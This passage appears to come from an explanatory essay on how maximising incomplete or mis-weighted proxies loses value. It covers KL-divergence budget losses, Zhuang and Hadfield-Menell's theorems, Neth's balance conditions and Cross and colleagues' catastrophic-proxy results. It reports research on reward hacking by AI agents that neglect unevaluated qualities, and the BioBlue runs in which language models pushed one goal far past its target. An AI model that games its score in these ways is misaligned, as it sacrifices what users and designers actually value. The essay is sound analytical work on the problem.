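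When told to maximise the expected average of all 105 variables, the agent spends some money on the unknown ones, but almost nothing on those that Armstrong calls "stiff", which cost 40 times as much to raise. This can change when he replaces the average with the minimum, so that only the lowest of the 105 counts. With few stiff variables, the agent gambles that people do not care about them. Once there are 40, the chance that people care about none of them is below 2%, so the agent raises every variable together.

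### The household budget

Suppose an agent does the shopping for a household with a budget B. It buys an amount xⱼ of each good j at a price pⱼ, and the household's utility is

u = Σ cⱼ ln xⱼ,

where cⱼ measures how much good j matters. If the cⱼ add up to 1, they are the goods' shares of value. With logarithms, doubling the amount of a good always adds the same utility, so each further unit adds less than the last.

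Let sⱼ = pⱼxⱼ/B be the share of the budget spent on good j. Then ln xⱼ = ln sⱼ + ln(B/pⱼ), and since the agent controls only the shares, it maximises Σ cⱼ ln sⱼ. Utility rises with sⱼ at the rate cⱼ/sⱼ. If that rate is higher for one good than for another, moving money from the second to the first raises utility, so the rates are all equal at the best division. Because the cⱼ and the sⱼ each add up to 1, sⱼ = cⱼ whatever the prices, so a good with half the value should get half the budget.

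If the agent works from mistaken value shares qⱼ, it will spend the budget in those proportions. The shortfall is then

Σ cⱼ ln cⱼ − Σ cⱼ ln qⱼ = Σ cⱼ ln(cⱼ/qⱼ).

This sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the true shares from the mistaken ones. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes KL divergence as a measure of how different two distributions are, calculated by weighting the logarithm of their ratio by one of them. Here the weights are the true shares. If the cⱼ add up to C instead of 1, the shortfall is C times the divergence.

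If two goods matter equally, their true shares are 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the budget by k adds ln k to utility, so a utility loss of L is equivalent to losing a fraction 1 − e^(−L) of the budget.

| Shares the agent uses | Loss in utility | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 2.76 | 94% |

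Moderate mistakes do little harm. An agent that thinks one good matters 1.5 times as much as the other wastes only 2% of the budget. But the loss grows without limit as the share spent on the second good approaches zero, and an agent that leaves a good out entirely does as badly as if it had lost all the money.

If a household used to spend 95% on one good and the agent reduces that share to 90%, the household is 0.32 better off than before, even with a shortfall of 0.51.

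KL divergence is not symmetric, so overvaluing a good and undervaluing it can lead to very different losses. If the true shares are 0.99 and 0.01 and the agent spends half on each good, the loss is 0.64. Even if the second good is worthless, the loss from an even split can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, because the household wastes only half its money. The loss from undervaluing a good has no upper limit, so an agent unsure whether something matters should usually spend something on it.

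The loss is unlimited because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which assumes that the household cannot do without any of the goods. If the household already owned as much of the second good as a tenth of its budget would buy, the loss from spending nothing more on it would be 0.55. Many qualities start above zero, and a proxy that only fails to add to them does limited damage. That limit disappears if the optimiser can use up the existing stock, for example by cutting the checks a news site already does.

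### How fast value diminishes

In the comments on Armstrong's 2019 post, a reader objects that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could bring back milder versions of the same problem. Averaging over several possible rates may not help, because the functions that diminish most slowly will dominate the average. Armstrong replies that rescaling the functions would prevent this. Rescaling deals with their size, but someone still has to decide how likely each rate is.

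Economists have tried to measure one such rate, the elasticity of marginal utility. It is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when a person's consumption rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0, value rises linearly with consumption, and if it is 1, value rises with the logarithm of consumption. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which British officials use to compare present and future benefits, lists values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and adopts 1.0. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, put the most likely range for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommend 1.25. Hammitt (2026) argues that every method of estimating how the value of income changes requires strong assumptions, so analysts must choose the resulting weights by judgement.

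Errors within that range matter less than the dispute might suggest. Suppose two goods have equal prices and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The best budget shares are 80% and 20% if the elasticity is 1, and about 72% and 28% if it is 1.5. An agent that assumes 1 when the true elasticity is 1.5 wastes the equivalent of 3% of the budget. If it assumes 0.5 when the true elasticity is 1, it spends 94% on the first good and wastes about 11%. If it assumes that value is linear, it buys none of the second good, which is as bad for the household as having no budget. Recognising that value diminishes at all therefore prevents most of the damage in this example, although the commenter is right that a wrong rate causes losses. Income is one of the better-studied cases, and estimates for something like the accuracy of headlines would probably be much rougher.

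The household model's loss formula assumes that people judge a budget by its KL divergence from their ideal. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule and four others by asking people in Israel how they would ideally divide a public budget, then having them choose between pairs of budgets that differed from that ideal. The KL rule and one based on the angle between two budgets did better than the other three, but neither described most people. In the comparison where it did worst, each of these two rules correctly predicted at least nine choices out of ten for only a fifth to a quarter of participants. The test was demanding because it used the pairs on which two rules disagreed most.

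One of their smaller polls, which included only people whose ideal budget gave the same amount to two issues, fits the model less well. Under the KL rule, these people should not mind which of the two gets more. But 13 of the 31 favoured the same issue in every choice. Evidently, people can want equal shares for two issues and still mind a cut to one more than an equal cut to the other, so an agent cannot tell from the shares alone how much a mistake will hurt.

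Another poll supports the general idea of diminishing value. Amster and colleagues asked people to choose between one ideal year followed by one far from ideal, and two years that were each moderately off. A large majority of answers favoured the two moderate years. The poll excluded people who try to balance one year against the next, so this preference suggests that doubling a deviation more than doubles how bad it feels, as in the household model.

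### When a little is enough

Once people have enough of some qualities, they don't value having more. A reader may want a headline to be accurate enough not to mislead, but not care about further precision. A proxy that ignores such a quality may still be unsafe to maximise, even though people need only a little of it.

On the quarter circle M² + H² = 1, suppose the value of H rises steadily to 0.2 at H = 0.1 and then stays there. H can contribute at most 0.2, the same as in the linear case with λ = 0.2. The best point is now M = 0.995 and H = 0.1, which is closer to the maximum of M than the best point in the linear case, at M = 0.981. But maximising M still leaves H at zero, which loses the full 0.2 from H to gain 0.005 in M. The shortfall is therefore 0.195, about ten times the linear figure of 0.020.

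When H saturates quickly, maximising the proxy does no harm if the option with the highest M has enough H. Among the five headlines, A has the most clicks and an accuracy mark of 20. If the editor needs only 20 marks and gets nothing from more, A is the best headline at every weight, because all five reach 20. If the editor needs 60, B is best at λ = 0.5, and A scores 17 less than B. A score that omits H gives no information about whether the option with the highest M reaches the required level.

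Some goals have a point beyond which more is harmful, as with body temperature or blood sugar. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models stay within such limits when their instructions describe them. They told two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep one or two quantities near a target over 100 turns, and gave them their rewards and penalties after each turn. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but when given two, they tended to push one far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini finished 10,978 units above a target of 100.

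In another task, the models divided 10 units a turn between two goals with logarithmic rewards and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from the eleventh turn it gave everything to the first goal. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154, whereas an even division would have brought both to 615. The logarithmic rewards came to about 254 points out of a possible 337, and the imbalance penalty on the last turn was 460.

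The objective here included both goals and their diminishing returns, but the models still ended up maximising one of them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task only ten times per model and reported no failure rates, so their results show that this can happen but not how often. Newer models may also behave differently. An explicit hint to balance the goals reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training on simple sums of rewards may have caused the failures, but also that the models may just have been repeating their own earlier moves. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

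## What happens to qualities the proxy leaves out

A click count doesn't measure whether an article was accurate, worth reading, or fair to the people in it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a model with any number of such qualities. They proved that maximising an incomplete proxy drives every quality it omits to the lowest possible level, and that under certain conditions there is no limit to how badly off this can leave people. The first result has a short proof, and most of the later debate is about when the second one applies.

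### Attributes, resources and floors

The model describes each state of the world as a list of numbers, each measuring one attribute that people value. Combined utility U rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

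In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an AI system called the robot receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, because nobody can list everything they care about. The proxy rises with each attribute it counts. The robot starts from some initial state, moves through feasible states, and eventually raises the proxy as high as those states allow. The model includes no other assumptions about the route.

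When the model has one counted attribute and one omitted attribute, it is the earlier case of M and H, and the frontier consists of the states that use up all the resources. Neth's example of happiness and beauty is an instance of this model. Neth notes that the model also applies to people who maximise a metric, such as test scores in education.

### Why omitted attributes fall to the floor

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, if the robot settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there.

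Suppose the robot has maximised the proxy at a state where some omitted attribute, such as the accuracy of headlines, is still above its floor. The robot could lower accuracy slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't count accuracy. This would free resources for something the proxy does count, such as clicks. Because resource use changes without jumps, the freed resources would allow at least a small increase in clicks, which would raise the proxy. The original state therefore couldn't have been the maximum.

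Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. At first this may help its research. But time is limited, and the count doesn't measure whether a paper is significant or original, so the department ends up publishing many variations on one paper.

The proof does not use combined utility, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Neth uses the same omission to extend the theorem to proxies that contain nothing people value. Suppose people care only about happiness, and the robot maximises beauty because the two have gone together in the past. Under the constraint from his earlier example, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the robot ends with beauty at 4.25 and happiness at 0. The past correlation does not protect happiness, because the robot can always gain a little more beauty by giving up some happiness.

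The proof depends heavily on the cost function. In a published review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS complained that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" without much discussion. These assumptions exclude cases like dairy farming, if sick cows give less milk, because letting the herd's health slip then makes a given yield harder to reach and frees no resources. A farmer who maximises yield will look after the cows as far as this helps yield, so their health will end above its minimum, though perhaps below the level people would choose.

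The robot must also be able to make the trade in small amounts. If it can only choose from a fixed list of headlines, it can't make one slightly less accurate to get a few more clicks, and the headline with the most clicks may happen to be accurate.

Theorem 1 applies only to proxies that omit at least one attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to proxies that count every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates.

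### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks content for users. Combined utility is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a page. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

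Suppose the minimum for every attribute is zero. The highest possible total is then 20, with each attribute at 5. Maximising a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality raises each of them to √50, or about 7.07, and reduces diversity and well-being to zero.

| Attributes the proxy adds up | Level of each counted attribute | Combined utility | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.00 | 20.0 | 0 |
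| 3 | 5.77 | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Each further omission lowers combined utility by more than the one before. The proxy's weights also affect combined utility, which ends at 12.6 instead of 14.1 if the proxy gives revenue three times the weight of engagement quality.

Whether this makes things worse depends on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine starting from a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. If revenue and engagement quality start at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, combined utility is 16 and some resources are unused. The robot could raise revenue and engagement quality together, first with the unused resources and then by taking equally from diversity and well-being. Combined utility would climb to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The robot would continue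 past this point because its proxy would still be rising, and combined utility would fall to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plot of the example has the same shape, with combined utility rising at first, levelling off and then dropping quickly. They repeated this with every possible pair of attributes in the proxy, and each time combined utility ended lower than it started.

### How low utility can go

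Theorem 2 is about how much harm an incomplete proxy can do. Its condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every level of utility u, the set of all affordable states with utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, is compact. A set of points is compact if it includes its own boundary and fits inside some finite box. In this model, that means nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without running out of resources or dropping below u.

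By the theorem, Compactness holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in this sense: for any omitted attribute and any level of utility, however low, maximising the proxy ends with utility at or below that level if the attribute's floor is low enough.

The proof that Compactness leads to this danger extends the argument for Theorem 1. Because the set fits inside a box, the omitted attribute has a lowest value in it. The floor for that attribute is set below this value. Among the states in the set that respect the floors, one has the highest proxy score, and its omitted attribute is still above the floor. The robot can therefore lower that attribute, use the freed resources to raise one the proxy counts, and score higher than any state in the set. Its final state is therefore outside the set, and since that state is feasible, its utility is below u.

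Take happiness and beauty again, with combined utility x + y and the same constraint, but with beauty now able to fall below zero, which could represent ugliness. Among the states that satisfy the constraint and have a utility of at least 4, the lowest beauty value is about −0.26. If the minimum allowed value for beauty is lower than that, a robot that maximises happiness will end with a utility below 4.

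| Floor for beauty | Happiness at the end | Combined utility at the end | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.36 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | 7.32 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −5 leads the robot to give up all 5 units of beauty for only 0.07 more happiness.

When Compactness fails, some incomplete proxies can be harmless. In Neth's example, the possible states satisfy x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. The robot drives x to its floor, but each unit of x it gives up adds a unit of y, which contributes twice as much utility. Final utility is 10 if the floor for x is 0, and 15 if the floor is −5. A robot that maximised x instead would do unlimited harm, because final utility falls by one for each unit the floor for y is lowered. So when Compactness fails, some incomplete proxy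 is safe, but the designers might not have picked that one.

The recommender example doesn't quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case that does. In the example, each attribute uses resources equal to its square, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. A robot that maximises revenue plus engagement quality would therefore leave the other two attributes at zero, however low their floors were, and combined utility would never end below 14.1. The losses in their plot are consistent with starting points above that level, and could occur without the low floors that the theorem relies on.

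### Sensitivity

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test, based on what they call the sensitivity of an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the attribute's current level. The numerator is the utility that one more unit of the attribute adds, and the denominator is the resources that the unit uses up. Sensitivity is therefore utility per unit of resources.

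In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ), where sᵢ is its current level. At the starting point, revenue and engagement quality are at 2, with a sensitivity of 0.25, while diversity and well-being are at 6, with a sensitivity of about 0.08. The robot helps at first because resources do three times as much good in revenue and engagement quality, the attributes the proxy counts. At the best point, all four sensitivities are 0.1. Beyond it, diversity and well-being are more sensitive, but the robot keeps taking resources from them.

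With only two quantities, the sensitivity of H divided by that of M is λ|f′(M)|, so the slope condition tests whether H is more sensitive than M at the highest attainable M.

Proposition 1 lists three conditions that together guarantee Compactness:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero.
- Utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
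- The cost of an extra unit of any attribute never falls below some fixed positive amount.

Diminishing value and rising cost both reduce sensitivity, so either can satisfy the first condition. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, the outcome under these conditions is worse than not using the AI system at all if the floors are low enough.

The second condition, separability, is the most restrictive. It requires that the value of accuracy in a headline not depend on how many people read it, which is hard to believe. The NeurIPS referee called separability "an incredibly strong assumption". But the conditions in Proposition 1 are sufficient for Compactness, not necessary. Happiness and beauty, for example, fail the third condition because a unit of happiness takes fewer resources to produce the lower happiness already is, yet Compactness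 still holds.

### Neth's two objections to Compactness

Neth accepts the theorems but denies that Compactness explains when proxies fail. He argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee a loss, because a floor on beauty can limit the damage. When that floor is zero, maximising happiness is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3) but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), even though compactness holds in both cases. The robot would reduce beauty further if it could, but beauty cannot fall below zero.

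Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge part of this. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an earlier version of their proofs, names Compactness as the key criterion for Theorem 2. The published paper also requires at least one omitted attribute to have a low enough floor. Yet the same page describes the robot's states as "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", whichever attributes the proxy counts. That is true only if the floors can be as low as we like. In any actual case the floors are fixed, and the table for happiness and beauty shows how much depends on their level.

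Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below −10, say, every feasible state has a utility of at least −10. The set in the definition is then the whole set of feasible states, which extends downwards without limit when we ignore the floors, so Compactness fails. But a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. As an example, Neth replaces x + y with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states exactly as before, so the best point is still (3.32, 3.32) and maximising happiness still misses it.

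This second objection counts against Compactness as a general account of proxy failure, but not against Theorem 2, which is about unlimited harm and so doesn't apply when utility has a lower limit. The logistic function also makes the mistake look small, since utility is 0.999 at the best point and 0.986 at the robot's final state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone whose values had that shape would be right to worry less about the proxy than someone who valued x + y, at least when deciding what risks to take.

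### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions and combines each with Theorem 1. The theorem shows that attributes the proxy leaves out end up at their minimum values, and the conditions give reasons to think this is bad.

Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest combined utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.

Maximising the proxy puts every omitted attribute at its floor. If Minimal Balance holds, that state cannot have the highest combined utility, so the proxy's maximum differs from the true one and falls short of it. Neth calls this shortfall the ideal proxy loss. He also uses it to set a limit: discovering and maximising people's true utility is worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by no more than the ideal loss. For happiness and beauty with a floor of zero, that limit is about 2.4.

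Actual Balance is the condition that some attribute that the proxy leaves out starts above its minimum, and the initial state is better than every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum.

This proves deterioration, because the robot's final state has the attribute at its floor and every such state is worse than the initial one. Actual proxy loss is therefore above zero. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because the best state is at least as good as the initial one and so cannot have the attribute at its floor either.

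In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the robot starts, because beauty is 3.32 at the best point. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but fails from (2, 2), where the value is 4, less than the 4.25 available with no beauty. Together, the two conditions correctly distinguish these starting points, which Compactness could not do.

Compactness can also hold without Minimal Balance. Neth changes the constraint so that feasible states satisfy 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither attribute below zero, and sets combined utility to x + 2y. At equal levels, the omitted attribute x now uses eight times as much of the limit as y and adds half as much utility. The best state has x at zero and y at about 3.58. A robot that maximises y reaches the same state, so it does no harm even though the condition of Theorem 2 holds.

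When the proxy omits several attributes, Actual Balance is a stronger condition than deterioration requires. The recommender starts at a utility of 16 and ends at 14.1. For Actual Balance to hold, 16 would have to be higher than the utility of every state in which well-being alone is zero, or of every state in which diversity alone is zero. But the best state without well-being has a utility of 17.3, as does the best state without diversity, so Actual Balance fails even though the recommender makes things worse. Deterioration only requires the initial state to have a higher utility than every feasible state in which *all* the omitted attributes are at their floors, and the best of those has a utility of 14.1. Neth's informal description, that minimising everything outside the proxy makes things worse, is closer to this weaker condition than to his formal one.

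The conditions also differ in how precisely they require people to measure utility. Compactness can hold for one utility function and fail for another that ranks every state the same way, as the logistic example shows. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. A person who doubts that anyone could put a number on the value of a community's well-being can therefore still accept Neth's two conditions.

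### How plausible the two conditions are

Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy corresponds to the deal that some of them would make without consulting the others. Minimal Balance requires only that the best deal give something to at least one person who was left out.

That seems modest, especially when designers leave attributes out because they are hard to measure rather than unimportant. It also becomes more likely as the number of omitted attributes grows, because one valuable omission is enough. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that AI agents with many tools have a large number of unmeasured qualities. Each tool adds at least one quality, whether the agent used it correctly, and many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passed one tool's output correctly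 to the other. If every pair matters, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 20 tools bring at least 210. Wang and Huang expect developers' evaluation effort to grow more slowly than the number of qualities. Their count doesn't measure how much each quality matters, and they propose a test of their prediction but do not run it.

Minimal Balance can fail in ordinary cases, such as the frontier H = 1 − M² at λ = 0.2, where the best option has no H. The condition is most likely to hold when a little of an omitted quality takes very little effort to produce or is very valuable. Economists call an extreme version of this the Inada condition, under which the first bit of effort on a quality is infinitely productive, so the best plan always puts some effort into it.

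A high floor can also make Minimal Balance fail. If a planning law kept beauty at 3.5 or above, the best state the law allowed would have beauty at exactly 3.5. A robot that maximised happiness would choose that same state, because the law would prevent it from reducing beauty any further.

Even when Minimal Balance holds, the shortfall may be trivial. On the quarter circle, the condition holds for every λ above zero, but at λ = 0.05 the shortfall is only 0.001.

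Actual Balance is a much stronger claim, since it compares the present with everything the optimiser could achieve. Neth argues for it on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that existing arrangements usually have some reason behind them. He mentions Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why someone built it. In his example of the publishing department, the research is reasonably significant now, and it would be worth less if its significance fell to the minimum, however many papers the department published.

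This argument is persuasive for a department that is doing well, but weaker for one that is already failing and has little to lose, or for an optimiser that brings in a lot of new resources. Suppose the limit on happiness and beauty rises from 20 to 65. Maximising happiness alone now gives a utility of 6, the same as the starting point (3, 3). But the best attainable utility has risen to about 10.04, so the shortfall has grown from 2.40 to 4.04. A productive optimiser can thus leave everyone no worse off than before while falling further short of the best attainable outcome. However, if people cannot do without the omitted quality, no amount of extra happiness would make up for losing it, and Actual Balance would still hold however much resources increased.

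### Whether and when the floor is reached

Theorem 1 assumes that the robot has access to every attribute and that it gives no weight to those the proxy omits. Either assumption may be false for a real system.

Another NeurIPS referee objected in 2020 that engineers build AI agents for specific, limited tasks and test them before use, whereas the model assumes a system able to do almost anything. A recommender, for example, cannot drain resources from parts of life it does not affect, but more attributes are at risk when developers give a system more tools. Rohin Shah, who edits the *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote in the issue that covered the paper that he does not much like picturing AI risk as a utility maximiser pursuing the wrong reward function, though he added that this is probably a minority view.

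Wang and Huang relax the assumption that omitted qualities carry no weight. They start from the economists Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI agent responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its designers actually want, which it has absorbed to some extent in training. Unevaluated qualities therefore get some weight, but less than they should. Wang and Huang prove that these qualities never get more effort than the best plan would give them, and usually get less.

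How much less effort an agent puts into a quality the evaluation leaves out depends on how quickly effort pays off. Suppose two qualities matter equally, but the evaluation covers only the first, at its proper weight. If the evaluation drives half of the agent's behaviour, the agent acts as if the second quality mattered half as much as the first. When each quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the first and 20% on the second. The total value is then about 5% below the best plan, compared with 29% below if the agent ignored the second quality.

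The square root meets the Inada condition, meaning that its slope grows without limit as effort approaches zero. Suppose quality instead grows as ln(1 + e), where e is effort, and the agent has one unit of effort in total. The same agent then puts no effort into the second quality, even though it gives that quality half its proper weight. So an omitted quality can fall to its minimum even if the agent cares about it.

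Wang and Huang also note that an unevaluated quality can benefit from effort spent on a related one. For example, careful reasoning may improve both an answer's accuracy, which the evaluation checks, and its coherence, which it doesn't. They expect this to reduce the neglect of the unevaluated quality but not to remove it, as long as the two qualities are imperfectly related.

Even a robot that meets every assumption of the model may take a very long time to do harm. These theorems describe only the end of the optimisation, and Neth stresses that they give no information about its speed. They also leave open how utility changes along the way. In the recommender example, utility starts at 16 and might rise to 20 before falling to 14.1. It might instead fall to 4 first, if the robot lets diversity and well-being drop to zero before it raises revenue and engagement quality, and then climb to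 14.1. Stopping the robot partway could therefore leave people better or worse off than at the start, depending on the path.

Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails. He adds that predicting when it will fail would require stronger assumptions about how the optimiser moves. Remedies such as changing the proxy along the way depend on that timing, because someone has to notice the decline while some of what people value remains.

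## Adding the human judgement to the objective

The obvious remedy for a score that does harm by ignoring accuracy is to add accuracy to it. The news site could ask its editor to mark every headline for accuracy, then maximise clicks plus some multiple of the marks. Somebody has to choose that multiple and will probably get it somewhat wrong. Let μ (mu) be the weight on H in the score, while λ is still the weight that people actually give H.

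### The cost of a wrong weight

On the quarter circle M² + H² = 1, an optimiser that maximises M + μH ends at M = 1/√(1 + μ²) and H = μ/√(1 + μ²). People still value the result at M + λH, which comes to

U = (1 + λμ)/√(1 + μ²).

If λ is 1, the best attainable utility is 1.414, and maximising M alone gives 1.000. Maximising a score with μ = 0.5, half the right weight, gives 1.342, which recovers about 82% of the shortfall.

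| Weight in the score, μ | U when λ = 1 | Shortfall | Share of the shortfall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.414 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.095 | 0.320 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 1.213 | 0.202 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.342 | 0.073 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 1.406 | 0.009 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.414 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.342 | 0.073 | 82% |
| 10 | 1.095 | 0.320 | 23% |

The margin for error is narrower when people care less about H. At λ = 0.2, any μ above about 0.42 gives a utility below 1, so a designer who slightly more than doubles the right weight does worse than one who ignores H. At μ = 1, utility is 0.85.

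Small errors do little harm on a rounded frontier because, at the best point, M exchanges for H along the frontier at the rate people would accept. A short move along it in either direction therefore leaves them almost as well off. For a small error, the shortfall is roughly (μ − λ)²/(2λ³|f″|), where |f″| measures how sharply the frontier bends at the best point, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. The household that spent its budget in slightly wrong proportions lost little for the same reason.

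The formula divides by the frontier's bend, so it doesn't work on a straight frontier, where the optimiser chooses an endpoint. On the line H = 1 − M, suppose people give H a weight of λ = 1.1 and the score gives it μ = 0.9. People would choose all H and no M, but the optimiser chooses all M and no H, which gives them a utility of 1 instead of 1.1. On the quarter circle, the same error in the weight reduces their utility by 0.007, less than a tenth as much.

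Whatever the shape of the frontier, the loss is at most |λ − μ| times the difference in H between the option the optimiser selects and the option people would prefer. The selected option scores at least as high on M + μH as the preferred one, so any loss must come from the gap between the two weights. A small error in the weight can still cause a large loss if the two options differ greatly in H.

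*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an extreme case in which an agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or go on to a terminal goal. Reaching the terminal goal brings a very large reward, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the score mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a small share of the reward, the agent stays there, because it receives on average a twentieth of the terminal reward per step, more than it would average by going on. The mistaken reward is small relative to the terminal reward, but it is large in absolute terms and the agent collects it at every step.

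### Scores that count everything

A weighted sum with the wrong weights is a mild error. Cross and colleagues study a much wider class of scores called tradeoff proxies, which includes any continuous score that rises with every attribute people care about, whatever rates it uses to trade one against another. In their example, a program manages a restaurant's budget, and the attributes that matter are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals, so the attainable combinations lie under a curved frontier. They prove that every point on that curve is the best point for some tradeoff proxy, even the end where the program gives up customer satisfaction completely.

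The theorem shows that requiring a score to count every quality guarantees little on its own. The score M + H²/2 rises with H at a fixed M, but along the quarter circle it equals 1 at (1, 0), about 0.99 at H = 0.5, and 0.5 at H = 1. An optimiser therefore picks (1, 0) and sacrifices all of H, as it would if the score omitted H. No weighted sum with a positive weight on H would pick that point. M + H²/2 does because it gives almost no weight to the first bit of H and more to later bits, the reverse of diminishing returns. Designers who know that people mind most about losing the last of a quality could reject such a score.

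Cross and colleagues use "catastrophic" in a technical sense. They define an optimiser as any process that raises the expected score as its power grows and, in the limit, ends up almost certainly in states whose score is close to the maximum. A score is η-catastrophic if every such process, from any starting distribution that gives all states a chance, eventually brings expected human value down to η or below. It is simply catastrophic if η is the lowest value any state can have. When the attainable states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to people.

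So the damage depends on how bad the worst point on the frontier is. On the quarter circle with λ = 1, both ends are worth 1, so no tradeoff proxy can do worse than ignoring H. With λ = 0.2, the end with no M is worth only 0.2, so a badly chosen proxy that counts H can do far worse than one that ignores it.

A fully catastrophic tradeoff proxy requires a state that neither dominates any other state nor is dominated by one. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural". It occurs among the five headlines, where A has the most clicks and the lowest mark. The score M + 0.05H selects A, and for anyone with λ above 0.8, A has the lowest combined utility of the five. The score is then catastrophic under the definition, even though the result is only that a website runs its most misleading headline. "Catastrophic" here means that the proxy selects the worst available option,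 and how bad that is depends on the options.

### Scores that are nearly always right

The other two models of Cross and colleagues leave out the attributes and instead concern how often a score may be wrong. In the first, the world has a finite number of states, and people and the agent each give every state a value between 0 and 1. The designers guarantee that the two sets of values differ on at most some share of the states. If people give no state a perfect 1, a catastrophic score can meet this guarantee even when only one state may be wrong.

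The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value three of the four settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A score that matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 is right about 75% of the settings, yet maximising it selects the crash. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and one wrong value could still lead to a crash being selected.

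The test tolerates more errors when some states are perfect. If people gave the first setting a value of 1, the crash could at best tie with it, so a catastrophic score would also have to rate that setting too low. It would then be wrong about two of the four settings. In general, when people use at least three different values, a catastrophic score must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other.

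In the second model, the state of the world varies continuously. The designers guarantee that the score is within some tolerance of human value, except on a set of states that their sampling would rarely hit. However small they make the tolerance and this set, a catastrophic score can still meet the guarantee. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding to people's own values a thin spike whose peak is at the state people value least, and then making a few more adjustments. The spike can be so thin that random testing almost always misses it, but its peak is the highest score, so a powerful enough optimiser goes there.

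These theorems prove that such scores exist, but they do not give the probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the score in their continuous proof is "not particularly natural". Estimating the probability would require a distribution over the scores that training tends to produce. They mention a preference for simple functions as a candidate, but the estimate would depend heavily on how one measures simplicity. The theorems still count against inferring that a score is safe to maximise because its average error on random samples is low.

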